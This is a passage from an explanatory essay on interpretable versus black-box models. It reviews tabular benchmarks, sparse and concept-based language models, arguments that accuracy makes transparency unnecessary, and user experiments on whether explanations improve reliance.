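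*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets, is a harder test. Its readable model is the explainable boosting machine, an additive model that also has terms for pairs of features. The table compares it with two black-box models. All three were tuned, and each combines several versions of the model.

| Method | Elo rating | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (a neural network) | 1,569 | 6.4% |
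| LightGBM (many decision trees added together) | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,292 | 14.4% |

Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, reflect how often one method beats another. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that with a 400-point gap, the higher-rated method is expected to win ten times for every loss. The 277-point gap here means RealMLP should beat the boosting machine on about five out of six datasets.

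The last column shows how large the difference is. If the boosting machine's error on some dataset is 10, the best method's error would on average be about 8.6. Even RealMLP falls short on this measure, because different methods win on different datasets. The readable model is often less accurate, but usually not by much.

The gap has probably grown since then, because networks trained in advance on many tables have raised the standard. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) gives one of them, LimiX-2-1016, a rating of 1,998 among 109 entries. In *TabAbax* (2026), the best method's error was on average only 4.4 percent lower than that of another method, Kumo-Tabular. Ratings depend on which models are compared, so subtracting the boosting machine's 2025 rating from LimiX-2-1016's would not give a reliable gap.

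Other additive models have done better against their rivals. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 300 datasets. The model ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at sorting cases into categories.

The researchers also tested the models on data that differed from the training data. For each of 22 datasets, they held out a region of the data for testing. The additive model's accuracy fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of them. On average, its drop in R², a score whose maximum is 1, was 0.25 smaller, but two datasets account for more than half of that average, and the median difference was about 0.12. This matters for a lender, whose future applicants may not resemble past ones. However, the researchers chose the held-out regions to be difficult and tested only this kind of change.

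An additive model can also be readable in principle but not in practice. A model with 20 inputs has 20 curves and up to 190 maps of pairs. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the maps in popular additive models are so irregular that nobody can usefully check them against what experts know. Koike restricted each map to a single smooth hill or dip. On six datasets, this simpler model was about as accurate as an additive model without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with pairs. Some of the accuracy of the best additive models may therefore come from detail that people can't interpret.

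No single readable method suits every problem. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into categories, and methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train. A developer who finds one simple model inaccurate has therefore not shown that the problem needs a black box.

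### Images

A short list of rules about pixels would be useless for classifying pictures, because a single pixel means almost nothing. Rudin describes a readable model that instead compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a bird, it might compare the head and throat with those of a typical clay-colored sparrow, then add up the weighted similarities. According to Rudin, these neural networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from.

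This is a weaker kind of readability than a scoring system offers. The comparisons produce the answer, but the earlier layers of an ordinary neural network determine what counts as similar. Someone can see that the model matched two heads but not which features of the heads it used.

### Language models built to be readable

Researchers have tried to make language models readable by limiting how many weights they have or how many neurons can be active, or by requiring predictions to be in terms of named concepts.

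In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

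One circuit closes quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention component carries that information to the end of the text. The circuit has just 12 parts and 9 connections.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Very long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. The correct prediction is strong evidence for this explanation of the circuit, because nobody had been looking for the failure.

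Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and say these models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain many of the remaining weights individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

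Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a model with 8,192 neurons in each of five layers, but let only the eight most active in each layer affect any one token. They measured readability by how well a language model's descriptions of 100 neurons predicted when those neurons would be active, a test on which guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Description score |
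|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Ordinary model with the same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary model with the same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |

The sparse model needs eight times as many neurons to predict text equally well. An ordinary model of the same width as the sparse one would predict text better but be harder to read. The increase in width may be manageable, since reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight required only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same.

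Small groups of neurons also accounted for individual predictions. In 14 of 15 extra examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons preserved at least 95 percent of the predicted word's probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. But the model had learned only from simple children's stories, and Korznikov and colleagues accept that a model this small can't represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world.

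The company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs explain that they labelled training text with over 33,000 concepts and trained the model to express its predictions in terms of them. The score of each candidate word is an exact sum of contributions from these known concepts, from unnamed concepts that the model learned by itself, and from a remainder.

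In Steerling-8B, concepts account for a measured average of 87.6 percent of a word's score. If, for instance, known concepts contributed 2 to the score, unnamed ones 1.5 and the remainder 0.5, the concepts' share would be 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5 percent. This share includes the unnamed concepts, so it overstates how much of a prediction a reader could put into words. It also covers only the model's last step. An ordinary transformer still determines how active each concept is, so a user could see that a concept contributed to an answer without seeing how the model arrived at that concept.

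Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10 percent of the scores of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Some of the gap may therefore come from less training rather than from the concepts. In smaller experiments, adding concepts reduced performance slightly, the reduction did not grow with scale, and larger models were more interpretable. The researchers predicted from those experiments that concepts would account for 91.5 percent of Steerling-8B's scores, but the actual share was somewhat lower.

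### The gap with frontier systems

Chatbot developers can fairly say that no readable model can replace a frontier system today. The models of Gao and colleagues and of Korznikov and colleagues are far too small. Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, so their 10 percent figure is not the gap with the best commercial models. If the estimate for weight-sparse models held at large scale, a laboratory would need at least 100 times its current computing power to build an equally capable readable version. It would be harder to argue that no readable model ever could, because the Sparse Transformer and Steerling-8B seem to require much smaller sacrifices than weight-sparse models.

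This reply does not help a bank that uses a chatbot to assess mortgages, because it does not need a model that can also write code or discuss history. The relevant comparison is between the chatbot and an additive model trained on the bank's own loan records, and the bank can test both on past applicants whose outcomes it knows.

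## The argument that better performance makes transparency unhelpful

Suppose a bank tests a readable model and a black box on its past applicants, and the black box makes fewer mistakes. The developer of the black box can then argue that publishing its learned algorithm would do the bank's loan officers no good. The argument has four premises:

1. The system makes better decisions than the user would make alone.
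2. The user wants good decisions.
3. Inspecting the system's reasoning improves decisions only if the user can tell good reasoning from bad.
4. A user who decides less well than the system can't reliably tell the difference.

If all four are true, inspection does not help the user. It may even do harm, because a user who mistakes good reasoning for bad will overrule correct decisions. Explanations can also create false confidence. *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* (Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, 2024) found that people who believed they could look up an explanation felt they understood an algorithm better, even if they never read it.

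People who make this argument often leave the fourth premise unstated, though it is the weakest. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. For example, someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can check a finished grid in a minute.

### Medicine and government

The philosopher Alex John London gave a well-known medical version of the argument in 2019. As *Black-box assisted medical decisions* summarises it, doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still can't explain why lithium stabilises mood. Structural engineers can explain their decisions because their science is fairly complete, but medical science is full of gaps. Patients therefore already depend on treatments that nobody can explain, so relying on a black box would not be new. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that doctors should avoid relying on such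 systems in a straightforward way, but it calls London's point the best objection to its own view.

A good explanation can also mislead in medicine. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they had a plausible theory that this would prevent the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. A patient who had chosen the treatment with the best explanation would have had a more extensive operation for no added benefit.

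However, aspirin and lithium became accepted treatments through evidence that patients who took them did better. A model's score on old medical records is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model's predictions matched what happened, not that patients do better when doctors follow the model. The comparison works best for a model that researchers have tested in a clinical trial.

Some doctors accept the argument anyway. *Building a house without foundations?*, an interview study of AI in intensive care in 24 countries, quotes one who sees it as a major benefit that "AI can do things that we can't understand".

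In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2019) make a similar case for government. They distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public see the information that officials hold, from "reasoned transparency", which requires officials to explain why they acted. Even if an agency published its code and training data, it would struggle to describe in plain words how a machine learning system reached its results. But Coglianese and Lehr think it could still give adequate reasons for a decision about, say, a disability claim. It would have to disclose:

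- what the system is meant to predict and what it is trained to optimise;
- how often it is right on test data;
- the results of checks that the program ran as designed;
- the data it used about the person, so that he or she can correct mistakes.

Coglianese and Lehr compare such a system to a thermometer. An inspector who penalises a business for storing food at the wrong temperature has to show that the thermometer is accurate and that they used it properly. Coglianese and Lehr add that courts don't try to look inside officials' minds either.

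Coglianese and Lehr give the example of a lawsuit over the beluga whales of Cook Inlet, Alaska. A US agency had listed the whales as endangered because a statistical model estimated a 26 percent chance that they would go extinct within 100 years and a 70 percent chance within 300. The state of Alaska challenged the model, and the court sided with the agency, partly because nobody had proposed a better one. Coglianese and Lehr point out that the judge considered the model's predictions and its peer review but did not ask why the model performed well.

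The case shows that a court can reasonably rely on a model without studying it. But the judge could do so partly because independent scientists, including some from Alaska's own wildlife department, had already examined the model's details.

### The double standard

Another defence of black boxes is that human decision-makers are black boxes too. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics demand more of machines than anyone demands of people. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the equal opacity argument. People often don't know what caused their decisions, and they may make up their reasons afterward. Since society accepts such reasons from people, it should accept similar ones from machines.

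Psychologists have found that people sometimes make up reasons for their choices without realizing it. In one experiment that Peters describes, participants chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

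People also overrate how well they understand other people's decisions. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) reports three online experiments with about 400 participants each. Participants rated how well they understood the way a human expert or an algorithm makes a certain decision, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half of them first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to show people how little they know.

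| Decision | Decider | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Risk of reoffending | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Job interview | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Job interview | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Diagnosis from a scan | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
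| Diagnosis from a scan | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

Having to explain the process lowered the ratings for human experts about two to three times as much as it lowered the ratings for algorithms. Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that an expert does the same. In another experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that people find it very hard. After trying to explain how a judge does it, the first group lowered their ratings by 1.38 points and the second by 0.48. When participants tried to explain how an algorithm does it, what they had been told made no significant difference to how much they lowered their ratings.

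In five experiments with 2,699 participants, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found the same illusion about medical decisions (*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*). They report that the illusion contributes to people's reluctance to use medical AI.

These experiments help explain why people complain more about opaque algorithms than about opaque judges. They do not show that the two are equally opaque, because they measured how well members of the public felt they understood the decisions. A fellow judge might understand them quite well. Even if judges are just as opaque, one could respond by asking more of judges. Bonezzi and colleagues instead warn against holding "inscrutable yet more accurate algorithms" to a higher standard than people. In *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, Young (2022) replies that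 much depends on whether the algorithms are more accurate, which is still to be demonstrated for hiring, health care and criminal punishment.

Peters objects that giving a reason can change what a person does next. A recruiter who says that she rejected a candidate for lack of experience has partly committed herself to treating the next candidate the same way, and her colleagues may notice if she doesn't. An explanation method such as LIME can produce the same sentence about a hiring model, but the sentence does not change how the model treats the next candidate. Peters claims only that this difference sometimes makes a person more transparent and trustworthy than a machine. He also reports Jocelyn Maclure's objection that institutions make up for individuals' poor self-knowledge, for instance through judicial norms and checks by other people.

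A defender of black boxes can answer that a fixed model doesn't need to make commitments, because it normally treats identical cases identically. That is a real advantage over people, but the model may still behave in ways that don't fit the reason somebody gave for its decisions. Zerilli later proposed a better test, which Peters quotes: explanations of a machine should predict its behaviour at least as well as people's explanations of their own behaviour predict what they do.

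A machine could do better than a judge by that standard. An investigator can run a loan model twice on the same application, changing only the applicant's age, and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can do this with a judge, who would remember the first hearing. But the investigator needs access to the model, so the comparison with people supports at least that much openness. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people in two kinds of situation.

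### Justification in place of transparency

Another version of the argument is that people affected by a decision need to know why it is correct. Philosophers call this justifiability, and it is different from knowing how a system reached the decision.

Suppose a hospital's system advises a patient against an operation, and its learned algorithm gives weight to her postcode. The postcode may stand in for several things that matter, such as how far she lives from follow-up care. Learning that the postcode counted wouldn't tell her whether the advice is good, and might lead her to reject good advice. It would be more useful to tell her that her heart condition makes the anaesthetic dangerous and that a long recovery would conflict with what she has said she wants. She and her doctor can check both reasons, and it doesn't matter to them whether the system used either one.

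A second model could write such justifications without access to the reasoning of the first. Defenders of this approach argue that a justification for a wrong decision has to contain a false statement or a bad inference, which an expert may spot. Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, has published a related argument that government agencies should keep explaining their decisions in ordinary language, to the same standard as when people make them. On this view, the agency then remains fully responsible for the decision, however it reached it.

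But there may be a reasonable justification for either decision. Suppose a bank rejects one applicant because his debts exceed 30 percent of his income, and accepts another with the same income and debts because the debts are below 40 percent. Either limit would be a sensible policy. If the bank's model applies the stricter limit mainly to people of one ethnic group, the letter explaining each decision will still look reasonable.

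Auditors could catch this without opening the model by comparing the bank's stated reasons across many decisions. This works well where there are plenty of similar cases, but less well for a rule that affects few people or has not yet affected anyone, because there would be little or nothing to compare. Auditors would then need to run invented applications through the model or examine its weights.

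Justifiability is most convincing when the user can check the justification against facts, as the patient and her doctor can. It is less convincing for predictions. If a model estimates that a prisoner has a 70 percent risk of arrest, no fact he can check today would make that figure correct, so he can only ask how reliable the model is and what it took into account.

### When overruling the system pays

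Some arithmetic shows how much the user's judgement has to contribute. Suppose a system is right 95 percent of the time and its user, working alone, is right 85 percent of the time. The user reviews the system's outputs, flags those that look suspicious, and replaces each with his or her own answer, which is still right 85 percent of the time. Let *h* (for hits) be the share of wrong outputs that the user flags, and *f* (for false alarms) the share of right outputs flagged.

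- Gain from correcting wrong outputs: 0.05 × *h* × 0.85 = 0.0425*h*
- Loss from spoiling right outputs: 0.95 × *f* × 0.15 = 0.1425*f*

Overruling improves accuracy only if 0.0425*h* is greater than 0.1425*f*, so *h* must be more than about 3.4 times *f*. If the system is right 99 percent of the time, the gain shrinks to 0.0085*h* and the loss grows to 0.1485*f*, so *h* must be more than about 17.5 times *f*. The table gives the results for 1,000 decisions.

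| System's accuracy | Wrong outputs flagged (*h*) | Right outputs flagged (*f*) | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 10% | 25.5 | 14.3 | 96.1% |
| 95% | 60% | 20% | 25.5 | 28.5 | 94.7% |
| 99% | 60% | 10% | 5.1 | 14.9 | 98.0% |

The user in the first row is ten percentage points less accurate than the system but still improves its results. The fourth premise is therefore too strong, because someone who is worse than the system at deciding can still be useful for catching its mistakes. But the third row supports the argument. Once the system is accurate enough, a user with the same skill at spotting errors makes the results worse, because so few errors remain that the user spoils more correct outputs than they fix wrong ones.

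Overruling flagged outputs reduces errors whenever more than 15 percent of them are wrong, because the user's own error rate is 15 percent. In the first row, 30 of the 125 flagged outputs, or 24 percent, are wrong. A sensible user will therefore sometimes overrule a system that is probably right in that case. This follows from the assumption that the user's own answer is right 85 percent of the time, whether or not the system is right.

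That independence assumption is strong, because cases that are hard for the system are often hard for people too. Suppose the user is still right 85 percent of the time overall, but only half the time when the system is wrong. The gain then falls to 0.025*h* and the loss to 0.125*f*, so *h* must be more than five times *f*. If the user has information that the system lacks, the ratio can fall below 3.4. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, whereas a doctor may accept several false alarms to catch one missed cancer.

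An explanation is useful in this setting if it helps the user flag more wrong outputs without flagging many more correct ones. Only experiments with users can show whether it does.

### Average accuracy and the case at hand

A system's average accuracy may be a poor guide to how reliable it is on a particular decision. Suppose a system is right 98 percent of the time on common cases, which make up 90 percent of the total, and 68 percent of the time on rare ones. Its average is 95 percent. A user who is right 85 percent of the time on both kinds should leave the common cases to the system and decide the rare ones alone. Together they would be right 96.7 percent of the time, more often than either would be separately.

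The user in this example needs only to recognise the rare cases, so the developer could publish the system's accuracy for each kind of case instead of explaining how the system works. This is enough if somebody has divided the cases in the right way. But there are countless ways to divide patients or borrowers, and the system may perform poorly on a combination of characteristics that nobody thought to measure. Knowing something about the learned algorithm can suggest which combinations to test.

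The user may also have information that the system lacks. A loan officer, for example, may have heard that an applicant's employer is about to close. To decide whether to overrule the system, the officer mainly needs to know whether it had that information, and a list of its inputs would show this. *Building a house without foundations?* gives a similar example from anaesthesia, where patient monitors run on patented algorithms and show the doctor a single number. One doctor explained that a skilled user can look at the raw brain-wave recording and form an independent opinion. So users can check some systems without seeing the algorithm, as long as they can see the evidence.

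### What the system is accurate at

A system can be very accurate at predicting something that is not quite what people want it to predict. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automation pushes decisions toward whatever is easy to count. They accept that this may suit a weather forecast, but say that decisions about people's welfare also involve emotion, morality and value judgements, which machines cannot currently incorporate. They add that when people and machines decide together, attention can shift from the moral issues to the automated part of the decision.

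For example, a hiring system may learn to predict which employees past managers promoted. If those managers promoted their friends, a more accurate system will be better at finding people who resemble those friends. It would outperform human recruiters at predicting promotions, but that would be irrelevant to a company that wants the best staff.

Measures of accuracy can also be incomplete. A bank learns whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. A model that scores well on past borrowers may do worse on the kinds of applicant the bank used to reject.

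Coglianese and Lehr answer much of this by saying that an agency must disclose and defend its choice of what a system should predict, because that choice involves policy judgements. People can then object that promotions are a poor measure of merit without seeing the system's weights. This seems right but incomplete, because a system may pursue an acceptable goal by unacceptable means, for example by predicting repayment partly from signs of an applicant's religion. Disclosing the goal wouldn't reveal this, so someone would have to find it in the learned algorithm or design a test that exposes it.

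### Reasons other than accuracy

The second premise is true, since users want good decisions. But they and the people affected may also want to challenge a decision, give informed consent to it, learn from it, or hold somebody responsible for it.

Hospitals sometimes withdraw treatment that doctors consider futile, and families often dispute these decisions. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that a major cause of such disputes is a lack of openness about the main reason for withdrawal, which may be that the treatment won't work or that the hospital needs the resources for someone else. A black box that predicts survival seems badly suited to that conversation. The article considers the reply that greater accuracy may make up for the lost transparency. A better prediction is valuable to the family, but it doesn't tell them why the hospital wants to withdraw treatment.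 The hospital could explain that without understanding how the model works, as long as it knows that the model predicts survival and doesn't factor in cost.

*“Just” accuracy?* argues that when a hospital has to ration care, procedural fairness requires an explanation even from an accurate system. A patient who doesn't get the last bed in intensive care has reason to want more than an assurance that the system usually chooses well.

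Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* that giving people adequate reasons for decisions is part of respecting them as agents. An inscrutable prediction is therefore morally objectionable even when it is correct, though better predictions may outweigh that objection. They also worry that if agencies base many decisions on predictions nobody can explain, government could become more mysterious to the people it governs. This could reverse what the sociologist Max Weber called "disenchantment", the process in modern history by which people came to understand more and more of the world.

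Their objection applies only to predictions that people can't verify for themselves when they receive them. It doesn't apply to a face-recognition system, for instance, because a person can compare the two photographs. This limit makes the objection easier to accept and gives developers a way to answer it without explaining the whole model.

Defenders of the performance argument can reply that these aims call for reasons from the institution that makes the decision, and that the learned algorithm would rarely provide them. A list of weights doesn't help an applicant challenge a decision. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has made a similar point about transparency in general, which *Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish, Brigden and Hall, 2020) applies to medical AI. On this view, an organisation can disclose a great deal without communicating anything, because it can disclose information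 without considering what its audience can use. This is a good argument against treating published weights as an explanation. But if the institution bases a decision entirely on a model's output, it may not know its own reasons, and it then has little to communicate until someone has studied the model.

When the purpose of transparency is to learn from the algorithm, better performance makes transparency more useful. If a system diagnoses a disease better than doctors because it has found a pattern they missed, doctors who understood the pattern might become better at diagnosis themselves, and researchers might discover something new about the disease. But they might also mistake a correlation for a cause. Coglianese and Lehr point out that machine learning predicts outcomes and does not directly show what causes them. The pattern is therefore a hypothesis for researchers to test, but it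 is still a valuable one because the system is unusually accurate.

### People who can use what users cannot

The performance argument concerns someone who has to make a decision with the system's help, often in a few minutes. Auditors and regulators, by contrast, can spend weeks on a model, compare thousands of decisions, and call on specialists. They only have to find a fault in the system, even if they couldn't decide any case better than it does, and the developer can then correct that fault in every future decision. If a system handles a million applications a year and an auditor finds a mistake that affects 1 percent of them, correcting it helps 10,000 people a year.

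Ordish and colleagues stress that different people want explanations of different things, for different reasons. A patient may ask about one diagnosis, while a researcher may want to know how the model works in general. An explanation that is useless to one may help the other, so even if evidence showed that users gain nothing from seeing an algorithm, other people could still benefit.

A developer might answer that auditors can test the system from outside by submitting cases and examining the answers. They can learn a good deal that way, but they can't try every combination of inputs, and knowing the algorithm can help them choose which ones to try. OpenAI's researchers, for instance, studied the circuit in their bracket-counting model and learned from it that the model has trouble with very long lists.

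So even if every premise of the performance argument were true, it would justify withholding the algorithm only from users who can't benefit from seeing it. A developer who wants to withhold it from regulators too needs another reason, such as trade secrecy or the risk that people will learn to cheat the system.

### Accuracy in new conditions

The first premise is that the system decides better than the user. The evidence for this comes from past tests, but the user needs to know that it will still be true in the future. One of the intensive-care doctors in *Building a house without foundations?* said that everybody will be happy with a black box that works, until it stops working or people use it for cases it was not meant for.

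The network that catches half-signed forms shows how a perfect test record can hide a flaw. Its neuron A outputs 1 when at least one of the two boxes is signed. Suppose an office used neuron A alone, and tested it for a year in which nobody submitted a fully signed form. It would get every form right that year, but it would flag every fully signed form submitted later as half-signed. More tests on the same kinds of form would never reveal the problem, but anyone who read neuron A's three numbers could see it.

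This is also the weak point in the comparison with a thermometer. People know roughly when to distrust a thermometer because they know how it works. They can tell that a liquid thermometer is useless once the liquid freezes, without testing it at every temperature. A user who knows only that a model was right on 95 percent of test cases has no comparable way to tell where it will fail.

Kandul (2023) argues that people can control an AI system only if they can predict what it will do, but notes that they may not need an explanation to predict it. They could use its past accuracy instead. Developers can improve such predictions by testing the system in several places and on unusual cases, approving it only for the tasks it has passed, and monitoring its results after release, much as regulators do with medicines.

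Judging an algorithm by its past performance works well when conditions change slowly and mistakes soon come to light, as with a weather forecast. It works less well for a 20-year mortgage, where the bank may not discover for years that its model has stopped working. It also offers little protection against a rare failure that does great damage the first time it happens. In those cases, understanding the algorithm could give a warning that its track record can't.

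That understanding has to be good enough to rule out the failure in question. People may understand an additive model with a few smooth curves this well. Nobody can yet read enough of a large language model to rule out such failures, so publishing its weights would not immediately let users predict when it will fail. Its developer has to rely mainly on testing, and can at least disclose which conditions the tests covered.

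## Experiments on whether seeing the algorithm helps users

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people catch a system's mistakes by showing it to some users but not others and comparing their decisions. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Users can easily achieve either half alone by accepting or rejecting every recommendation.

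Most of these experiments showed participants post-hoc explanations, such as highlighted words or a short argument, rather than the learned algorithm. These explanations came from a separate method or even from a person. A bad result for highlighted words is therefore weak evidence about whether seeing the learned algorithm helps users, and interpreting each experiment requires knowing what its participants saw.

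### A model that anyone could read

In one set of experiments, people saw the whole learned algorithm. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of Manhattan with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, at $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and another used eight features.

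Some participants saw these numbers, while others saw only the apartment's details and the model's prediction. The two versions were about equally accurate and gave the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were meant to catch participants out. One, invented by the researchers, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 to the price for the two extra bathrooms because it did not account for the number of bedrooms.

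People who saw the two-feature model's numbers were clearly the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people given the eight-feature model as a black box followed theirs. Both groups would have done better on average by copying their model's predictions. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a model's numbers stayed closer to its inflated price than people who could not.

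Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran three more experiments to find out why.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the numbers on correcting the three-bathroom price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to those in the rest of the country | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price themselves before seeing the model | No significant difference |
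| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The most likely explanation is that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. Someone multiplying the number of bathrooms by $350,000 may not notice that three bathrooms is odd for a one-bedroom apartment. In the third experiment people had already looked closely at each apartment, and in the fourth the warning prompted them to do so.

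These experiments are strong evidence that seeing an algorithm doesn't help its users, because the participants saw all of it and understood it well enough to predict its output. But they were members of the public, doing one unfamiliar task for $1 to $2.50. An estate agent probably wouldn't need the warning about the bathrooms. The warning was also a simple remedy, although a real system would need some way to recognise unusual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to do this, or having people write down their own estimate first.

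The same numbers helped the researchers find a fault in the model, although they did not help people who had to price one apartment after another. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing how much the model added to the price for each bathroom, and they say that this kind of analysis would have been more difficult with a black box.

### Explanations that persuade

Several earlier experiments had found that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) re-examined these experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and noticed that the AI alone would have done better than the people it was advising, even when they had the explanations.

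| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake reviews (one experiment) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Spotting fake reviews (another experiment) | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Guessing a person's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrition in a meal | 46% | 75% | 74% |

When the AI is this much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its answers will raise their accuracy. Even a reassuring picture might have this effect. To test whether explanations help people choose which answers to accept, Bansal and colleagues needed an AI about as accurate as its users.

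The researchers recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks and ended up with about 100 in each group. In two of the tasks, participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive. The AI judged 84 percent of the 50 reviews in each set correctly. Participants earned an extra bonus on these tasks only if they got more than 90 percent right, so they couldn't earn it by copying the AI. The third task was a set of 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI scored 65 percent on these questions, and people working alone in a pilot study scored 67 percent.

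Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, either LIME highlighted the words that seemed to affect the AI's answer most, or a researcher picked a convincing phrase. No automatic method could explain the logic questions, so a researcher shortened the explanations in a preparation book. The book explained only the right answers, so the researcher also wrote an argument for each wrong one.

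On the beer reviews, people were 82 percent accurate alone and 89 percent accurate when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. The second figure was higher than the AI's own accuracy. When people also saw highlights for the AI's chosen answer, they were 88 percent accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either.

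This was because the explanations had two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 84 cases out of 100, and explanations raise people's accuracy by 2 percentage points on those cases but lower it by 10 points on the other 16. People then gain about 1.7 correct answers and lose 1.6, so their total hardly changes. In the earlier calculation about when overruling the AI is worthwhile, this amounts to fewer false alarms but also fewer hits.

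One exception was the book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by 5 percent on the cases the AI got wrong. Most of those cases were easy for people, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

They also gave people the case for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but doubting an answer helps only if the person then finds the right one, and people's final accuracy did not improve significantly.

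The experiment is good evidence that explanations can persuade people of wrong answers, but much weaker evidence about the effects of seeing the learned algorithm, because participants saw none of it. The arguments for wrong answers to the logic questions came from a person whose job was to make them sound good, and LIME's highlights came from a simple model that imitated the AI. A faithful explanation of a mistake might give people a good reason to reject the answer, for instance by showing that the AI had ignored the last sentence of a review.

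Accepting a wrong answer can also be reasonable. A person who has no idea whether a review is positive, but knows that the AI is usually right, should accept its answer, even though it will sometimes be wrong. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* therefore accounts for what people already believed when it compares a black box with an interpretable model. It counts people as relying too much only when they rely on the model more than the available information justifies. Counting every wrong answer people accepted would make explanations look worse than they are.

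### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together.

The researchers used Hedges' *g* to compare results across different tasks. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much individual scores typically vary), with a correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

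| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever of the two did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the people | −0.54 |
| The same, where the people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |

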